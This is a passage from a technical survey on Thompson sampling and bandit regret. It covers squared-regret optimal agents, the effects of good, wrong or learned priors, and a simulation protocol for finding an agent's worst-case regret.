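The same guarantee holds when the horizon is random and unknown to the agent, and when rounds are weighted by any sequence that never increases over time, such as geometric discounting. It does not extend to dependent arms. In the earlier problem with 1,000 ordinary arms and an extra arm whose reward identifies the good one, an agent that plays the extra arm first makes one mistake, while Thompson sampling makes about 500.

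The factor can fail badly for regret, because some mistakes are larger than others. Suppose arm 1 has a known mean of 0.5, and arm 2 has a mean of 0.51 or 0, each with probability one half. In a single round, either arm is the wrong choice with probability one half. Playing arm 1 has an expected regret of 0.005. Thompson sampling plays arm 2 half the time and has an expected regret of 0.1275, about 25 times as much.

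### Minimising squared regret

Qu and colleagues propose a regret benchmark that does not depend on the horizon. Their objective is the expected sum of r_t², the squared expected regret of round t, over an unlimited number of rounds. If this sum is V for an agent, the agent's regret over any T rounds is at most √(VT), by the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the entropy bound. Thompson sampling keeps the sum finite, and the agent that minimizes the sum has the smallest constant in front of √T in this bound.

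Only the square works, because a higher power gives a bound that grows faster than √T. A lower power would give a bound that grows more slowly than √T, which would contradict the minimax lower bound unless the sum is infinite for some prior.

Because the objective never mentions the horizon, the optimal choice depends only on the posterior:

V(posterior) = min over q of [r(q)² + Σ_a q_a E[V(next posterior) | arm a]],

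where q is the list of probabilities of playing each arm and r(q) is the expected regret it gives. The squared term makes randomising worthwhile, unlike in the reward-maximising recursion.

When one of two arms has a known mean, the equation has an exact solution. Let the known mean be 0 and let θ be the unknown mean of the other arm. The optimal agent plays the unknown arm with probability E[max(θ, 0)]/|E[θ]|, or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. For a normal posterior, with its mean measured in posterior standard deviations, the two agents compare as follows.

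| Posterior mean of the unknown arm | Thompson sampling plays it | The squared-regret optimum plays it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 40% |
| −1 | 16% | 8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

Thompson sampling explores too little when exploring sacrifices little expected reward and too much when it sacrifices a lot. The optimal agent always plays the unknown arm when its posterior mean is at most 0.276 standard deviations below the known arm's mean. In the first row, the unknown arm has the higher expected reward and is the only source of information, yet Thompson sampling plays the known arm in 31 per cent of such rounds.

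Something similar happens when both arms are uncertain. Suppose the posteriors are Beta(5,4) and Beta(7,7). The first arm has the higher mean and the agent has pulled it less often, so it is the better choice for both reward and learning. The optimal agent plays it every time, but Thompson sampling still plays the second arm about 40 per cent of the time. Qu and colleagues explain this by showing that both agents minimise a formula with the same structure, the squared regret of the round plus a penalty on playing greedily. In Thompson sampling, the size of the penalty reflects uncertainty about which arm is best. In the optimal agent, it reflects the conflict between earning reward now and learning for later, which can be absent even when the agent is very uncertain.

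Multiplying Thompson sampling's penalty by a constant does not fix the problem. For every constant other than 1, Qu and colleagues find a prior under which the agent settles permanently on one arm even though the other may be better.

In their simulation with two Bernoulli arms, uniform priors and 200,000 runs, the squared-regret optimum had 30 per cent less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. Thompson sampling's regret was therefore at least 43 per cent above the lowest achievable at that horizon, which can be no higher than the squared-regret optimum's. Information-directed sampling was almost indistinguishable from the squared-regret optimum over those rounds.

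Qu and colleagues also tested policy improvement, a correction that needs less computation. The agent calculates the squared regret that Thompson sampling would incur from each possible next posterior, then chooses the current round's probabilities to minimise the total. One step closed about 90 per cent of the gap. With more than two arms, the corrected agent never randomises between more than two in a round, whereas Thompson sampling gives some probability to every arm that might still be best. The calculation is so far practical only for two Bernoulli arms, and they suggest using neural networks for larger problems.

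An evaluator with a small problem can therefore measure the shortfall. Thompson sampling's shortfall of 30 or 40 per cent is modest for an agent that needs no planning, but a test against √(2KT) would never reveal it.

### What a good prior can gain

How much an informative prior helps depends on what the agent knows. Knowing which arm is probably best lowers the entropy bound only moderately, but some other kinds of knowledge stop regret from growing.

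Bubeck and Liu study two arms whose means, μ* and μ* − Δ, the agent knows, without knowing which arm has which. Thompson sampling treats the rewards as normal with variance 1 and the two assignments as equally likely. A pull of either arm is then evidence about both. After t pulls, the posterior odds on the worse arm are

exp(−tΔ²/2 + Δ × noise),

where the noise is the sum of the random errors in the rewards and typically has size √t. With Δ = 0.1, the median odds after 2,000 pulls are about 1 in 22,000.

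They prove that the regret on either assignment is at most

Δ + 578/Δ

for every horizon. The rewards need not be normal as long as their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. The constant is very loose. For Δ = 0.1 the bound is 5,780, which is more than the agent could possibly lose in fewer than about 57,800 rounds. Treating the logarithm of the odds as a random walk gives a long-run regret of about 4 ln 2/Δ for normal rewards, or 28. An older policy by Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet has a smaller proven bound of order 16/Δ, but Thompson sampling appeared to outperform it in Bubeck and Liu's limited simulations.

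Less precise knowledge is also enough. Suppose the agent has K arms and knows only the best mean and a number ε that no gap falls below. Bubeck and Liu give a variant of Thompson sampling that treats rewards as slightly noisier than they are, with variance 3/2, and has regret of at most

Σ_a [Δ_a + (80 + ln(Δ_a/ε))/Δ_a]

over the inferior arms, again for every horizon. If all the gaps are 0.1 but the agent knows only that they are at least 0.01, the 80 becomes 82.3. A vague lower limit on the gap thus costs almost nothing extra in the bound. They leave prior-dependent bounds of this kind for arbitrary priors as an open problem.

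A prior can also help by implying that the best arm rarely fails. Bubeck and Sellke (2019), in *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measure losses instead of rewards. They prove that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is of order √(K × E[L*]) up to logarithmic factors, where L* is the total loss of the best arm. Even ten uniform priors together imply that some arm is probably very good. The best arm then has an expected loss of 1/11 per round, or 909 over 10,000 rounds, so √(K × E[L*]) is 95, compared with √(KT) = 316.

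Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, ask what an agent loses when its correct prior is vague. They study a linear bandit with d features, in which the unknown vector has a normal prior with covariance matrix Σ₀. The noise has standard deviation σ and the feature vectors have length at most r. Up to logarithmic factors, Thompson sampling's regret is at most of order

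σd√T + dr√(trace of Σ₀).

The second term, which Zhu and colleagues call burn-in, is the one-time regret from learning the unknown vector to within the scale of the noise. Earlier bounds multiplied the two effects. With five features, σ = r = 1 and T = 10,000, the new expression is 511 and the earlier one 1,225 if each coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 10, they are 612 and 11,192. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound which indicates that no algorithm can avoid the burn-in. When rewards can be very large, a test over a short horizon may measure little besides burn-in.

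Shufaro and colleagues show that if an agent gathers at most R bits about which arm is best, its regret under the worst prior is at least of order √(KT × log₂K/R). Identifying one of ten equally likely arms takes 3.3 bits, so limiting the agent to one bit raises this expression by a factor of 1.8. Their upper bound for Thompson sampling with restricted observations is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(log₂K). They use these results to estimate how much regret an agent can avoid by getting information from an outside source, such as an expert or a language model.

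### Averages and individual runs

An agent with low Bayesian regret can still have very bad runs. Bubeck and Sellke prove that there are priors for which Thompson sampling has regret of order T in a constant fraction of runs, even if it sees every arm's loss after each round. These priors are over whole sequences of losses, which can change over time.

The example has two arms and T = 9,000 rounds. In the first 3,000 rounds, arm 1 loses 1 per round and arm 2 loses nothing. After that, arm 1 loses nothing, and a coin toss decides whether arm 2 also loses nothing or loses 1 in each of the remaining 6,000 rounds. The agent knows all of this except the result of the toss. Each arm is equally likely to have the lower total loss, so Thompson sampling plays each arm half the time in the first 3,000 rounds and loses 1,500.

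If arm 2 never loses, it is the best arm, with a total loss of 0, and the agent's regret is 1,500. If arm 2 turns bad, arm 1 is the best arm, with a total loss of 3,000. The agent notices within a few rounds and moves to arm 1, so its regret is about −1,500. The average regret is close to zero, far below √(2KT) = 190.

Even the low average regret is misleading, because a better agent is easy to find. An agent that plays arm 2 for the first 3,000 rounds and arm 1 afterwards loses nothing in either case, and its average regret is −1,500. Thompson sampling plays arm 1 in the first phase because that arm may have the lower total loss over the whole run, even though arm 2 is certain to be better in that phase. It gives up 1,500 units of reward and still easily satisfies the theorem.

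When each arm has a fixed reward distribution, Thompson sampling cannot have regret of order T in a constant fraction of runs. If a run's regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms played, it is never negative, so good runs cannot cancel bad ones. The Markov argument used earlier for instances then applies to single runs, and the share of runs in which Thompson sampling averages at least 0.1 regret per round is at most √(2KT)/(0.1T). For ten arms, this bound is 45 per cent at T = 10,000 and 4.5 per cent at T = 1,000,000. The bound at the shorter horizon is weak, so an evaluator should look at the upper quantiles of regret as well as the average.

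Some algorithms that don't use a prior keep regret low with high probability even against arbitrary loss sequences. Bubeck and Sellke consider it an interesting open problem to find a variant of Thompson sampling that does the same.

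## Testing a Bayesian agent when its prior may be wrong

The guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that the instance is drawn from the agent's prior. Suppose the agent has two arms and knows that arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5. It gives arm 2 a Beta(1,99) prior, which has a mean of 0.01, but arm 2's true mean reward is 0.9. This prior is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 98 failures in a row. Under it, arm 2 is better than arm 1 with probability 0.5⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, and Thompson sampling plays arm 2 with that probability in each round. Pulls of arm 1 reveal nothing about arm 2, so over 10,000 rounds the agent almost certainly never tries arm 2. Its regret is then 4,000, while √(2KT) is 200. With a uniform prior on arm 2, its regret would be about 1.

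The agent's Bayesian regret under its own prior is below 10⁻²⁵, so a test that draws instances from that prior would not detect a problem.

The opposite error, overrating an arm, causes much less regret because the agent pulls that arm and collects the data that correct the mistake. An agent that underrates an arm may never collect those data. Suppose the agent gives arm 2 a Beta(99,1) prior, with a mean of 0.99, and arm 2 really pays 0.1. The agent plays arm 2 in nearly every round at first, and after about 120 pulls the posterior mean is below 0.5. Over the whole run, the agent pulls arm 2 about 190 times, and its regret is about 75.

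The same asymmetry appears in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026). Their agent starts with rewards from a related task and a limit L_k on how far arm k's mean can differ between the two tasks. Their algorithm, which is related to UCB1, keeps logarithmic regret and has a smaller constant when the old data clearly rule out some arms. They show that the limit need only hold in one direction, so that no arm's new mean exceeds its old mean by more than L_k. If an arm violates this condition, the regret may still be logarithmic with a worse constant, but in severe cases the guarantee disappears.

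### How much probability the prior gives the truth

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied how a bad prior affects regret in a simple case with two arms and two candidate models, one of which is true. Let p be the prior probability of the true model. They proved that Thompson sampling's regret under that model is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. These upper bounds assume that a single reward can change the odds between the models only by a limited factor. Lower bounds of the same order show that the rates cannot be improved in general.

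The bad-prior lower bound uses two models, a true one and a false one. Arm 2 has mean 1/2 in both, while arm 1 has mean 1/2 + Δ in the true model and 1/2 − Δ in the false one, with Δ = 1/√(8pT). Only pulls of arm 1 help the agent tell the models apart. In each round, the agent plays arm 1 with probability equal to its current posterior probability of the true model, which starts at p. If that probability stays near p, the agent pulls arm 1 about pT times, which is too few to detect a gap of order 1/√(pT). It can therefore incur regret Δ in most rounds, for a total of order √(T/p).

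With p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the gap is 0.035 and the agent would pull arm 1 about 100 times at its starting rate. The average of 100 tosses has a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the gap. Treating the log-odds as a random walk gives an estimated regret of nearly 300, out of a possible 354. The proven constant, 1/(168√2), guarantees only that the regret is at least 4.2, so the theorem establishes the rate but gives little information about the size of the loss.

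For the good-prior lower bound, arm 1 has mean 1/2 and is the best arm, but the agent gives probability 1 − p to a model in which arm 2 is slightly better. Checking arm 2 adds at least √((1 − p)T)/(10√2) to the regret. With 99 per cent probability on one of two models, an agent's regret over 10,000 rounds has a scale of √((1 − p)T) = 10 if that model is true and √(T/p) = 1,000 if the other one is. An agent that gives each model probability 1/2 has regret of order √T = 100.

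The upper bounds rest on a property of Bayes' rule. Let p be the prior probability of the true model and p_t its posterior probability after t rounds. The average of 1/p_t over many runs stays at 1/p. Each reward multiplies 1/p_t by the probability the agent assigned to that reward, divided by the reward's true probability. The average of this ratio under the true probabilities is the sum of the agent's probabilities, which is 1. Because the average of 1/p_t cannot grow, the chance that the posterior ever falls from p to a lower value B is at most B/p. For example, a fall from 0.1 to 0.001 has at most a 1% chance.

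Liu and Li follow the agent until p_t either rises by half or falls to B = √(p/T)/Δ. This takes at most order 1/(BΔ²) rounds, each adding at most Δ to the regret, for a total of order √(T/p). A fall to B has probability at most B/p and adds at most ΔT, so it contributes at most another √(T/p) to the expected regret. In the remaining runs, the argument repeats with 1.5p in place of p. Each stage's regret bound is smaller than the last by a factor of √1.5, so the total is still of order √(T/p).

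A cruder argument works for any number of arms and models. Bayesian regret is an average over instances, so the regret on an instance with prior probability p is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p. With the entropy bound, this gives a regret bound of order √(T ln(1/p)/p) for the two-model problem, which is only a logarithmic factor worse.

Other algorithms that use prior knowledge have the same weakness. The regret bound of EXP4, an exponential-weights method that takes the prior as its initial weights, depends on p in the same way up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm has a better worst-case bound for any range of p. They leave open whether a modified version of Thompson sampling could be less sensitive to a bad prior and still benefit from a good one.

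It is sometimes better to measure the probability a prior gives to instances near the truth than the probability it gives to the exact truth. A uniform prior gives probability zero to any particular list of means, yet Thompson sampling with uniform priors has worst-case regret of at most order √(KT ln T) on Bernoulli arms. The best arm in one instance is nearly best in nearby instances, so probability near the truth is just as useful as probability on the truth itself. Beta(1,99) was so harmful because it gave tiny probability to every instance in which arm 2 is better.

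The prior's density is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the data would eventually overwhelm it, but the expected wait for the first pull of arm 2 is about 6 × 10²⁹ rounds. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) explains why worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling do not contradict the results on bad priors. The classical guarantees hold the problem fixed as the horizon grows, while in the analyses of bad priors the hardest instance can change with the horizon and have less and less prior probability.

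### Priors that are only slightly wrong

A designer may know that a prior is roughly right and want to know what the error costs. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. If the agent's prior is within ε of the true one and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Thompson sampling's expected reward changes by at most

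2T²ε.

The proof compares two copies of Thompson sampling, one with each prior. Given the same history, the probability that the copies choose different arms is at most the distance between their posteriors. Averaged over histories, this distance is at most 2ε in every round. The copies therefore choose different arms in some round with probability at most 2Tε, and if they do, their total rewards differ by at most T.

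The bound is useful for short tasks. Over 10 rounds with ε = 0.01, the agent's extra loss is at most 2. Over 10,000 rounds, ε would have to be about two in a million to keep the extra loss below 447. A nearly matching lower bound, T²ε/2, holds for some pairs of priors when there are far more arms than rounds. An agent loses this much if, in each round, it has probability ε of making a mistake that loses the reward from all later rounds.

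Simchowitz and colleagues extend the upper bound to agents that draw n samples from the posterior and play the arm with the highest draw, which makes the bound n times larger. Some Bayesian agents have no such guarantee. For example, if an agent always plays a certain arm whenever its prior gives that arm any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior can completely change its behaviour.

Cai and colleagues replace total variation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true prior from the agent's, which they write per arm for arms that are independent under the prior. They imagine a simulator that draws instances from the agent's prior. In the simulator the prior is right, so the entropy bound applies. The real world and the simulator differ by a limited divergence, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the difference in regret. The result is

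regret ≤ √(½KT ln K) + T√(½K × divergence per arm).

The penalty grows in proportion to T instead of T², but even small errors in the prior make it large. If the true means come from a uniform prior and the agent uses the nearly identical Beta(1.1, 1.1), the divergence is 0.0033 per arm. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the penalty is then about 1,300, on top of 339. If the agent uses Beta(2,2) instead, the penalty exceeds 10,000, the most any agent could lose. Thompson sampling would almost certainly do far better than these bounds with either prior. The bound proves that small errors have limited effects, but a designer has to run the agent to find out how large those effects are.

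### Priors learned from data

A prior often comes from past tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues show how to estimate Beta priors for Bernoulli arms. The agent plays one arm at least twice in each of many tasks and records its successes. The mean and variance of these counts determine α and β. Getting within ε of the true prior takes on the order of K² ln K/ε² tasks. For ten arms and ten rounds, limiting the extra loss to 1 requires ε = 0.005, which makes K²/ε² four million. Far fewer tasks were enough in their experiments. With six arms, ten rounds and correlated Gaussian means, an agent that estimated the means and the correlations from 5,000 exploratory tasks earned about as much as one with the true prior. The earnings of an agent that estimated only the means levelled off much lower.

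A learned prior can be too rough to help when there are few arms but very useful when there are many. In simulations over 50,000 rounds, *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) gave an agent a prior with a noisy ranking of the arms. The agent's regret was 588 with 20 arms, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling, and 174 with 2,000 arms, compared with 1,166 for Thompson sampling. With 20 arms there are 2,500 rounds per arm, enough to find the best one without a prior. With 2,000 arms there are only 25 per arm, so even a noisy ranking saves a lot of searching.

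The strength of a learned prior matters as much as its accuracy. *ParetoBandit* (2026) uses a bandit to choose which language model answers each request, with a prior that counts as about 1,164 observations. New data takes longer to outweigh a prior that strong. The paper also tests how wrong a prior can be before starting from scratch is safer, using priors fitted to data from a single subject, priors from a task on which all the models score alike, and priors in which the rewards of two models are swapped. Evaluators can easily copy the last test by swapping the best and worst arms in the training data.

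Language models can also supply the prior knowledge. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), a language model predicts the rewards of the arms the agent did not play, and the agent treats these predictions as data. With a badly framed prompt, the predictions raised regret above that of the plain algorithm, even though the model had relevant knowledge. To address this, the paper weights the predictions by how well calibrated they are.

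Some agents have no explicit prior. *PFN-TS* (2026) runs Thompson sampling with a network trained to imitate Bayesian inference on a broad range of simulated data sets, so the choice of training data takes the place of the prior. Cai and colleagues train a sequence model on past tasks to predict an arm's next outcome from its earlier outcomes and from context such as a news headline. In each round, the agent uses the model to generate all the outcomes it has not seen, one at a time, then plays the arm with the highest average. This is exactly Thompson sampling if the model is right.

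The agent must generate whole sequences of outcomes for each arm. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both have a 1/2 chance of landing heads on the next toss, but that toss would reveal every later outcome of the second coin and nothing about later outcomes of the first. An agent that generates only one future outcome per arm cannot distinguish the two coins, and its regret can grow in proportion to T.

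For these agents, the quality of the prior is the quality of the model's predictions. The divergence in the penalty is the model's excess prediction loss, which is its loss minus that of a perfect model. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for agents that see a context before each choice. In the paper's experiments, models with lower prediction loss also had lower regret. Designers can measure prediction loss before deployment, but they cannot calculate the penalty exactly because they do not know a perfect model's loss.

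An agent of this kind can also fail when the tasks change. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) trains a network to search for hidden points drawn uniformly in 20 dimensions, then tests the frozen network on points drawn from 25 different Beta distributions. The best variant's accuracy reached 94 per cent when the points clustered near the centre, but fell to 61 per cent when they were skewed toward one edge. The paper measures accuracy, but the same grid of priors would work for regret.

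### When none of the agent's models is true

So far the agent's prior has included the truth, or something close to it. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling with two candidate models of two Gaussian arms when both models are wrong. If the models recommend different arms, there are three cases. In one, the same model fits better whichever arm the agent plays, and the posterior converges to it. In the other two, regret can grow in proportion to T.

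Suppose the true means of two arms are 0.5 and 0.4. Model A predicts 0.5 and 0.1, and model B predicts 0.2 and 0.4, so each model is right about the arm it recommends. Once the agent leans toward B, it mostly plays arm 2, and the rewards match B's prediction. Depending on luck in the early rounds, the agent may settle on arm 2 forever and lose an average of 0.1 per round.

Now suppose that A predicts mean rewards of 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2, B predicts 0.4 and 0.8, and the true means are 0.5 and 0.4. When the agent believes A, it plays arm 1, whose rewards are closer to B's prediction. When it believes B, it plays arm 2, whose rewards are closer to A's prediction. The agent therefore keeps switching between the models however long it plays. On average, a pull of arm 1 favors B as strongly as a pull of arm 2 favors A, so the agent spends half its rounds on each arm and loses about 500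 in reward over 10,000 rounds compared with always playing arm 1.

### A simulation test

Since the bounds are loose and some priors exist only as trained networks, an evaluator has to run the agent on chosen instances. A basic test for rewards between 0 and 1, ten arms and 10,000 rounds has these steps:

1. Build instances in which nine arms have mean 1/2 and one has mean 1/2 + Δ. Use gaps Δ = c√(K/T) for c between 0.5 and 8, and add a few wide gaps such as 0.2 and 0.4 that stay the same for every horizon.
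2. Put the good arm in each of the ten positions, including the one that the prior rates lowest.
3. Run the agent many times on each instance and average the regret.
4. Take the largest average and compare it with √(2KT) = 447, which Lattimore and György's prior-free algorithm guarantees.
5. Repeat with T = 40,000, and then with K = 40 at the original horizon. For an agent with the √(KT) rate, each change should roughly double the largest regret.

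The units also need fixing in advance. If rewards run from 0 to 100, all the figures are a hundred times larger.

The next table shows why testing on one instance is not enough. One agent pulls each arm thirty times and then commits to the arm with the most successes. That agent's figures come from a normal approximation, and the others are exact up to rounding.

| Agent | Δ = 0.016 | Δ = 0.032 | Δ = 0.063 | Δ = 0.126 | Δ = 0.253 |
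|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 142 | 285 | 569 | 1,138 | 2,277 |
| Thirty pulls each, then commits | 140 | 265 | 480 | 690 | 400 |
| Always arm 1, which is best | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always arm 1, another arm is best | 158 | 316 | 632 | 1,265 | 2,530 |

Random play loses 285 at a gap of 0.032, well within the bound of 447, because no agent can lose much when the arms are that similar. At a gap of 0.2 it loses 1,800. The agent that commits after thirty pulls had a Bayesian regret of only 255 on instances drawn from uniform priors. Here it loses 690 at a gap of 0.126, where thirty pulls are too few to identify the best arm but a mistake already adds substantial regret. The agent that always plays arm 1 has zero regret until the evaluator makes a different arm the best one.

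For a competent agent, regret rises and then falls as the gap widens. If regret is still rising at the widest gap on the grid, the evaluator has not found the worst case. For example, the regret of the agent with the Beta(1,99) prior keeps growing with the gap.

The wide, fixed gaps are also necessary for the scaling test. If every gap on the grid is c√(K/T), the gaps halve when T quadruples. Random play then loses 0.9c√(KT), so its largest regret doubles, as a good agent's should, although it never learns. At a fixed gap of 0.2, its regret quadruples from 1,800 to 7,200, and it fails the test. The agent that commits after thirty pulls fails even without fixed gaps, because its largest regret rises from about 690 to about 2,700.

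### What a simulation can miss

An extra factor of √(ln T) in the regret is hard to detect in a simulation. Between T = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, it grows by a factor of 1.4 while √T grows by a factor of 31.6, so the slope of log regret against log T is 0.55 instead of 0.5. When T rises from 10,000 to 40,000, the regret grows by a factor of 2.15 instead of 2. An extra √(ln K) is easier to detect because K is smaller. Going from 10 to 40 arms multiplies the regret by 2.5 instead of 2. A lower-order term in the regret can hide or produce differences of this size, so a simulation is poor evidence for or against a logarithmic factor.

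If the standard deviation of regret across runs is 70 per cent of the mean, the evaluator needs about 4,900 runs to bring the standard error down to 1 per cent of the mean. Regret is less noisy when calculated by adding up the gaps of the arms played than by subtracting the rewards received from the best arm's expected total, because the total of 10,000 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 50 even if the agent makes no mistakes. The largest of many noisy averages also tends to be too high, so the evaluator should run the worst instance again with fresh random numbers and report the second figure.

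**Rare failures.** Suppose an agent locks onto an arm with a gap of 0.5, as Rothschild's discounted planner can, in one run in a thousand. These runs add 5 to its average regret at T = 10,000 and 500 at T = 1,000,000. A test with 100 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them.

**Instances off the grid.** If the agent reliably loses more than 447 on a single instance, its worst-case regret is above 447. Passing on finitely many instances does not by itself prove that its worst-case regret is at most 447, and a grid fine enough to cover the remaining instances is impractical. If two instances differ by at most ε in each mean, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the agent's behaviour to about ε√T, so the regrets differ by at most about εT^(3/2). With this bound, pinning the regret down to within 50 takes ε = 0.00005, or about 10,000 values for each mean, which for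 ten arms means 10⁴⁰ instances.

A designer can also tune an agent to the test. An agent whose prior assumes that exactly one arm is better and the rest are equal will do well on every instance in the basic grid, but it may do badly when the other arms differ or when two arms are close and the rest are far behind. The evaluator should therefore keep some instances secret and search for others that cause high regret, starting with those the prior makes least likely. Good results are still evidence only about the instances tested, so a worst-case guarantee needs a proof.

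### Is the worst instance a fair test?

An agent can do badly on a worst-case test because it uses its prior as intended. A designer who knows that most arms are poor wants an agent that ignores them, but any agent that ignores an arm does badly when that arm is the best. In the simulations with 2,000 arms, an agent with an accurate prior had a regret of 77, compared with 908 for Thompson sampling. Removing that prior to protect the agent against instances that never occur would make it perform worse. Sellke and Valiant point out that the usual regret analyses compare the agent with an oracle that knows the instance. Comparing it with the best agent that has the same prior is fairer, and Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as that agent. The worst instance also changes with the horizon, since its gap shrinks as T grows, so no single real problem is the worst case at every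 horizon.

These arguments are sound if the prior is right, but it is hard to know whether it is. Beta(1,99) looks like a modest claim that an arm succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. It also implies that the chance of a mean above 0.5 is about one in 10³⁰. Few people who choose this prior intend that, and no record of past arms could support it. Even a claim of one in a million would need data from millions of comparable arms. A prior's average behaviour is easy to check against data, but its extreme probabilities usually come from a convenient formula, and they determine whether an agent ever tries an arm.

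In ordinary prediction, a bad prior soon shows up as bad forecasts, but a bandit agent's errors can stay hidden. Cai and colleagues note that an arm the agent has screened out generates no data that could correct the mistake, so more rounds do not help. The logs of the Beta(1,99) agent show 10,000 pulls of an arm that pays 0.5, as expected, so someone reviewing them would see nothing wrong.

A small change to the prior can protect against such errors while adding little regret. Suppose the designer replaces Beta(1,99) with a mixture that gives 99 per cent weight to Beta(1,99) and 1 per cent to the uniform distribution. If arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.9, the agent first tries it after about 200 rounds on average, and its total regret is about 130, compared with 4,000 under Beta(1,99) alone. If Beta(1,99) was right, the agent pulls arm 2 about four times in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of about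 2. The designer would therefore need to be very sure of Beta(1,99) to reject the mixture.

Guarding against a wrong prior sacrifices little average performance in this example because the gap between the arms is very wide. When the arms differ by about 1/√T, finding out which is better takes a large share of the rounds. In Liu and Li's two-model problem, Thompson sampling with 99 per cent confidence in one model cannot have both low regret if it is right and the ordinary regret of an unsure agent if it is wrong. For narrow gaps, the evaluator has to decide how much average performance to give up for a better worst case, and cannot do so from the worst-case regret alone.

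The choice between Bayesian and worst-case regret depends largely on who chooses the instances. A website that runs thousands of similar tests a year can check its prior against the results, and its average regret per test will be close to the expected regret, so Bayesian regret is the natural measure. Worst-case regret is more relevant to a single trial with no close precedent, or to a market in which competitors react to the agent. In intermediate cases, an evaluator can still use the maximum regret but take it over a smaller class of instances, excluding only those that the designer can rule out with evidence. For example, if no advertisement has ever had a click rate above 10 per cent, the evaluator can exclude instances with a rate of 90 per cent.

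The benchmark then has to be lower for the narrower class of problems. Rewards from an arm that gives a reward 10 per cent of the time have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the agent can detect smaller gaps, and the hardest gaps are about 40 per cent smaller. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this lowers √(KT) from 316 to about 190. An agent with a regret of 400 on such arms is within the general bound of 447, but it has made poor use of what its designer knew about the arms.
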